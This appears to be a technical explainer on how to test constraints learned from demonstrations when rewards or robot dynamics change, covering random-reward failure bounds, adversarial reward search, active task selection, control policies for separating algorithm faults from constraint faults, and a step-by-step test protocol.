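The library robot's ban on noise didn't reduce its reward during the sale but reduced it by 80 in the fire, so a tester who tried only the sale would have passed the ban. A tester can estimate how often the learned constraint fails by drawing new rewards at random, or see how badly it can fail by searching for rewards likely to make it fail. Either way, the tester still has to find the cause of each failure, because the constraint may not be at fault.

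### Drawing rewards at random

Suppose the learned constraint fails under a share $p$ of the rewards a tester might draw. The chance of passing $n$ independent draws is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no draw has failed:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Rewards drawn, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
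| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With two failures in 100 draws, the bound is 6.2%. The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as any violation or a regret above a tenth of the best safe return.

Here $n$ is the number of rewards, not runs. In tests on new environments, it is likewise the number of environments. In each of its navigation experiments, *ILCL* transferred ten learned constraints to ten new environments and ran each of the 100 resulting policies 1,000 times. If none of those 100,000 runs had broken the true constraint, a bound based on the number of runs would have been 0.003%. But with only ten new environments, the bound for a new environment would have been 26%.

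The bound also holds only for rewards like those the tester drew. Suppose a courier's learned rule correctly bans the yard but gives the ward only a penalty of 4. The tester draws each route's value uniformly from a range. The courier breaks the true constraint when the ward's value minus 4 is higher than the values of both the corridor and the bay.

| Range of route values | Share of rewards under which the courier enters the ward |
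|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0% |
| 0 to 10 | 7.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 29% |

A tester who drew 100 rewards from the smallest range would see no failures and could correctly report a failure rate of at most 3% for that range. The failure rate for the largest range is ten times that limit.

Even within a fixed range, random rewards do not test all behaviour equally, because some policies are more likely than others to be optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows this for a common choice, drawing every reward value uniformly between −1 and 1. Suppose a robot has two steps and three options: spend both steps in one room, visit two rooms upstairs, or visit two rooms downstairs. If the five rooms have independent random values, staying in one room is best 38% of the time and each of the other options 31%. Staying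 doubles the room's value, whether good or bad, while the values of two different rooms can partly cancel out.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a tester repeatedly picks a goal room at random from a building's 50 rooms, any particular room has a 13% chance of never being picked in 100 draws. Lazzati and Metelli's remedy, designed for learning rewards, is to weight the rewards so that every policy is equally likely to be the one the expert demonstrates. A tester can do something similar by choosing a behaviour first and then writing a reward that makes it the best one.

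### Searching for rewards that cause failures

A deliberate search should include three kinds of reward:

- Rewards that make forbidden options attractive can reveal missing bans and weak penalties. They should cover acts that offered little during training, such as the courier's trip through the yard.
- Rewards that make safe but unvisited options attractive can reveal a constraint that forbids too much.
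- Rewards that no stored demonstration serves well can show whether the agent needs the learned constraint at all. The tester calculates the return of each stored policy and keeps the reward only if the best of them falls well short of the best safe policy. Otherwise, an agent could pass by replaying a demonstration.

To choose the first two kinds of reward, the tester needs some idea of what is forbidden and what is safe. If nobody has written down the true constraint, the tester can look for rewards for which the plausible constraints would give different results.

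Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do this kind of calculation for unknown rewards. In their example, a learner estimates how strongly Alice prefers one policy to another. Her actual preference is 0.39, but many rewards fit the six pieces of feedback the learner has, and they allow any value from −0.62 to 1.02. A learner that picks one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64, while choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82.

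A tester can calculate the same kind of range for constraints. The courier's deliveries through the corridor show that the ward is forbidden and the corridor allowed. Four constraints remain possible, depending on whether the bay and the yard are allowed:

| Reward (ward, corridor, bay, yard) | Bay and yard allowed | Only yard allowed | Only bay allowed | Neither allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 3, 2 (training) | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
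| 1, 3, 4, 8 | Yard | Yard | Bay | Corridor |
| 1, 3, 8, 4 | Bay | Yard | Bay | Corridor |

These constraints look the same under the training reward, but each one leads to a different pair of routes under the two new rewards. A person then only has to judge whether each trip was acceptable.

In larger environments, the tester cannot list every possibility. Lazzati and Metelli note in their paper on reward centroids that guarding against the worst possible reward is generally computationally hard, because it means maximising a convex function. Such a function can have many separate peaks, and a search may stop at a low one, so a failure may exist even if the search finds none.

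An unlimited search for failures may return a reward that nobody would ever use, because for any difference between the learned and true feasible sets, some reward exposes it. The tester should set a plausible range of rewards before searching. Failures found by the search do not belong in the estimated failure rate, because those rewards were selected for being difficult.

### How much it helps to choose the tasks

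In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) calculated how much a learner gains from choosing the tasks it sees. In their model, a person has a fixed personal reward $\theta$, which covers things like courtesy to pedestrians. Each task adds a known reward $R_t$, such as one for parallel parking, and the person does whatever is best under $\theta+R_t$. The learner tries to work out $\theta$, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

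If the learner can choose any task, it can find $\theta$ by repeated halving. Amin and colleagues use an environment in which the person starts in a random state and either stays there or leaves for a reference state worth zero. The person stays in state $s$ if $\theta(s)+R_t(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. If the person's value for being in the ward is −0.6, the search goes as follows:

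| Task reward for the ward | Person | Remaining range for $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | Leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.75 | Stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 0.625 | Stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |

Seven tasks are enough to find the value to within 0.01. The number of tasks needed for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. It does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them.

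The result is much weaker if the learner has to take tasks as they come, possibly in the least helpful order. It then proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$. Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid that contains every value of $\theta$ still possible, and the learner acts as if the centre were correct. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre. With $d$ unknown values, the learner makes at most

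$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes. For $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 1,065, whereas four well-chosen tasks would find all ten values to within 0.1. Some gap is unavoidable, since Amin and colleagues prove that any algorithm can be forced into a number of mistakes on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. If the same task arrives every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration, make no more mistakes and never find $\theta$. A long run of passes on similar tasks is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found $\theta$. Amin and colleagues guarantee that the learner has found $\theta$ to within $\epsilon$ once no possible task could cause another mistake.

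They also consider a learner that can choose the reward but not the environment, like a tester who changes only the reward. Such a learner can work out the person's values if the available policies differ enough in where they spend their time. If every policy spends equally long in a room, the learner can't find out how much the person values that room, whatever reward it chooses. A mistake about that value does no harm in that environment but may do harm in another.

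In this model, the personal reward is a penalty or bonus that a large enough task reward can outweigh. The same halving procedure can therefore measure a learned penalty if the tester uses it on the trained agent instead of a person. Suppose the corridor is worth 7, the bay and the yard are worth nothing, and the ward has a penalty of 4 that the tester does not know about. The courier uses the corridor when the ward is worth 10 and enters the ward when it is worth 20. Further tests at 15, 12.5, 11.25 and 10.625 show that the courier switches somewhere between 10.625 and 11.25. Subtracting the corridor's 7 gives a penalty between about 3.6 and 4.3.

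If the tester only wants to know whether the penalty holds within a plausible range of values, they need just one test, with the ward at its highest value and the other routes at their lowest. A courier that stays out of the ward in that test would also stay out at any less tempting combination in the range.

Amin and colleagues also suggest that, after the agent makes a mistake, the person should demonstrate the correct behaviour starting from the state where it went wrong. A demonstration from the usual starting point may never reach that state.

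In more recent work, Villin and colleagues tested a method that actively chooses between environments, using sets of 100 random mazes. A version that chose actively from the start, without first taking mazes in turn, did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn throughout did with 100.

It often selected mazes with no solution, which a tester might have discarded as useless. When walls block every goal, the modeled expert moves at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

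The benefit of active selection depends on how the training environments differ. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured the largest shortfall in return over 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments differed unevenly, the shortfall was 0.126 with active selection and 0.196 with environments taken in turn. When they all differed by about the same amount, the shortfalls were 0.029 and 0.032 respectively. No selection method can reveal a part of the reward that has no effect on behaviour in any available environment.

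### When the training algorithm is at fault

A violation under a new reward can occur even if the learned constraint is correct, because the training algorithm may fail to enforce it. This seems to have happened in *ILCL*, where a robot had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees in either direction.

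In the tests, 63.3% of runs broke the true constraint, although the average severity was tiny. The researchers give two reasons. The violation rate counts a run even if only one step breaks the constraint, and their Lagrangian training algorithm sometimes allowed violations of the learned constraint in exchange for more reward.

To judge the rule separately, they scored 1,000 runs that obeyed it. The violation rate then averaged 7.8% across four tasks:

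| Task | Runs that obeyed the learned rule but broke the true one |
|---|---|
| Avoid red regions, and blue ones until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% |
| Wipe a surface with enough force | 0% |
| Insert the peg | 11.2% |

These figures come from one example of a learned rule per task, whereas the 63.3% covers all the learned peg rules. If 11.2% is typical of those rules, the training algorithm must account for most of the violations. Let $q$ be the share of runs that obeyed the learned rule. Even if every other run broke the true constraint,

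$$0.633\le 0.112\,q+(1-q),$$

so $q$ is at most 0.41. At least 59% of runs would then have broken the learned rule as well.

The remaining 11.2% does count against the learned rule. For part of the insertion, the true constraint required the peg to stay within 0.0053 units of the supporting jaw, while the learned one allowed 0.0055. A peg 0.0054 units from the jaw would obey the learned rule but break the true one by only 0.0001 units.

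Filtering runs this way can make a learned constraint look better than it is, because the runs that obey it may be those with easy starting positions. The tester should also report how many runs the filter removed. For a soft constraint, the tester should filter whole policies by their average cost, because a policy can meet the limit on average while some of its runs exceed it.

The other control is the comparison policy trained with the true constraint. If even that policy is unsafe, the algorithm may be at fault. If it is safe, the tester can check both policies against both constraints:

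| Finding | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The test policy obeys the learned constraint but breaks the true one | The learned constraint allows too much |
| The test policy breaks the learned constraint | The algorithm did not enforce it, so the violation is not evidence against the constraint |
| The comparison policy earns more but breaks the learned constraint | The learned constraint forbids a better safe policy |
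| The comparison policy earns more and obeys the learned constraint | The algorithm missed a better policy that the learned constraint allows |

The last two rows distinguish excessive caution from a poor search, which return alone cannot do.

The multiplier is one source of trouble. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe its response in the standard method as "bang-bang", meaning that for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to the largest allowed value as soon as the cost passes the threshold. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the related problem of multiplier updates that oscillate during training. The final policy may come from a moment when the multiplier was too low, so a tester should score several policies from late in training.

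Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used a similar control on the original tasks. They trained two versions of a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions only as much as needed to keep the system safe. One version used safety labels from a learned constraint, and the other used the true labels.

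A simulated quadrotor collided in 17.1% of runs when the filter used learned labels and in 1.5% when it used true labels, so most of the collisions came from the learned constraint rather than the filtering method. But about half of the difference was due to a shortcut that Yang and Sibai had used to speed up constraint learning, and without it the collision rate fell to 9.3%. So even when a control shows that the learned constraint is at fault, the demonstrations may not be the cause.

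Planners can also fail because small errors in a learned model of how objects move add up at each step, until a plan that looked safe breaks the constraint. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) uses such a model, so it adds a safety margin around the plan and reports separately how often planning satisfies the inferred constraint. If the learner used a motion model to infer the constraint, errors in that model can also distort the constraint itself. Zhang and colleagues analyse this effect mathematically.

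### When the environment is at fault

A learned constraint that is correct for the demonstrator's robot can be wrong for another. Qadri and colleagues found with simulated cars that a learned constraint can forbid every state from which the demonstrator's robot could no longer avoid an obstacle, including some from which a more agile robot could.

Suppose a cart drives towards a wall. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so at speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. At 4 metres per second, it needs 4 metres. If the demonstrations are varied enough for the learner to forbid exactly the states from which the cart cannot stop in time, the learned speed limit 4 metres from the wall is 4 metres per second.

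Now the owner fits brakes that are twice as strong. The cart could pass the same point at up to 5.7 metres per second and still stop, but the learned rule limits it to 4. No reward would have revealed this difference with the old brakes, because the rule then ruled out only what was unsafe.

The reverse change causes no such loss. Suppose the learner had watched the cart with strong brakes and the tester then fitted weak ones. To avoid the wall, the cart must now slow down earlier than the learned rule requires, so the rule excludes no safe policy. Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the first robot is agile enough to avoid any obstacle at the last moment.

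They expect some excess caution when the first robot is only moderately agile. But they also assume that the less agile robot's unsafe region contains the more agile robot's. If so, a policy that keeps the less agile robot safe never enters the region the learned rule forbids, so there should be no excess caution here either.

This holds for a policy that plans ahead. A filter that checks only the next step could let the weaker cart go too fast for too long, so that it would be too late to brake by the time the rule required it.

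Qadri and colleagues also note that researchers often use agile robots. For these robots, the states from which failure is inevitable are almost the same as the obstacle, so learned constraints look less dependent on the robot in these experiments than they are.

### Changing the reward and the dynamics separately

A tester who changes the reward and the dynamics at once cannot tell which change caused a failure. A two-by-two design solves this by testing each combination. In the cart example, let the reward be the cart's speed as it passes a marker, and let its top speed be 5 metres per second. The old marker is 9 metres from the wall and the new one 4 metres. Each cell gives the speed under the learned rule, then the best safe speed:

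| | Old dynamics (weak brakes) | New dynamics (strong brakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward (marker at 9 metres) | 5; 5 | 5; 5 |
| New reward (marker at 4 metres) | 4; 4 | 4; 5 |

The regret is zero in every cell except the last, where it is 1, so neither change causes regret by itself. The strong brakes make a higher speed near the wall safe, and the new reward favors it. A tester who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one might wrongly conclude that the learned rule still contained part of the old task.

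The return alone would not reveal the failure either, because the cart earns 4 under the new reward with both sets of brakes. The best safe return rises from 4 to 5, so the tester has to calculate it separately for each cell.

The pattern of failures across the four cells points to the cause:

| Where the policy fails | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All four cells | The constraint or the training algorithm already failed on the original task |
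| Both cells with the new reward | The constraint depends on the old task |
| Both cells with the new dynamics | The constraint depends on the old environment |
| Only the cell with both changes | The new reward favours something that the new dynamics make possible or safe |

These causes are likely but not certain, because a training algorithm may also perform poorly on only one reward or one set of dynamics. The tester therefore needs a comparison policy in every cell, which means eight sets of training runs for each new reward.

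Few studies cover all four cells. The transfer tests in *ILCL* change the environment but not the kind of reward, so they fall in the top right cell. Yue and colleagues' gridworld tests change the reward and the share of random moves together, so they cover only the bottom right cell.

If the constraint depends on the old environment, the learner may need different features. Qadri and colleagues suggest features that do not depend on the robot's dynamics. For the cart, a constraint that uses only the distance to the wall could not include a speed limit based on the old brakes.

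### A test protocol

1. Define a failure, and set a plausible range for the new rewards, including their size, before training any policy.
2. Train a new policy with the learned constraint on the old reward and the old dynamics. If it fails, fix that problem before testing transfer.
3. Draw rewards at random from the range and train a policy for each. Sixty draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 5%.
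4. Add rewards that make forbidden options attractive, rewards that make safe but unvisited options attractive, and rewards that no stored demonstration serves well. At least one should offer the largest plausible gain for breaking the rule.
5. For every reward, train a comparison policy with the true constraint, using the same algorithm and the same amount of training. Check both policies against both constraints, and replay the stored demonstrations as a baseline. If nobody can write down the true constraint, have people judge the behaviour, and test the algorithm separately with an invented constraint of similar difficulty.
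6. If the dynamics will change too, test all four combinations of old and new reward and dynamics.
7. After a failure caused by the learned constraint, ask the demonstrator to start from the state where the agent went wrong. Test the corrected constraint on newly drawn rewards, since it may have been fitted to the old ones.
8. Report the number of random rewards, the range they came from, and the failure rate with its upper bound. List the failures from the deliberate search separately. For each reward, give the violation rate, the severity, the regret, whether the policy obeyed the learned constraint, and the results of the comparison policy.
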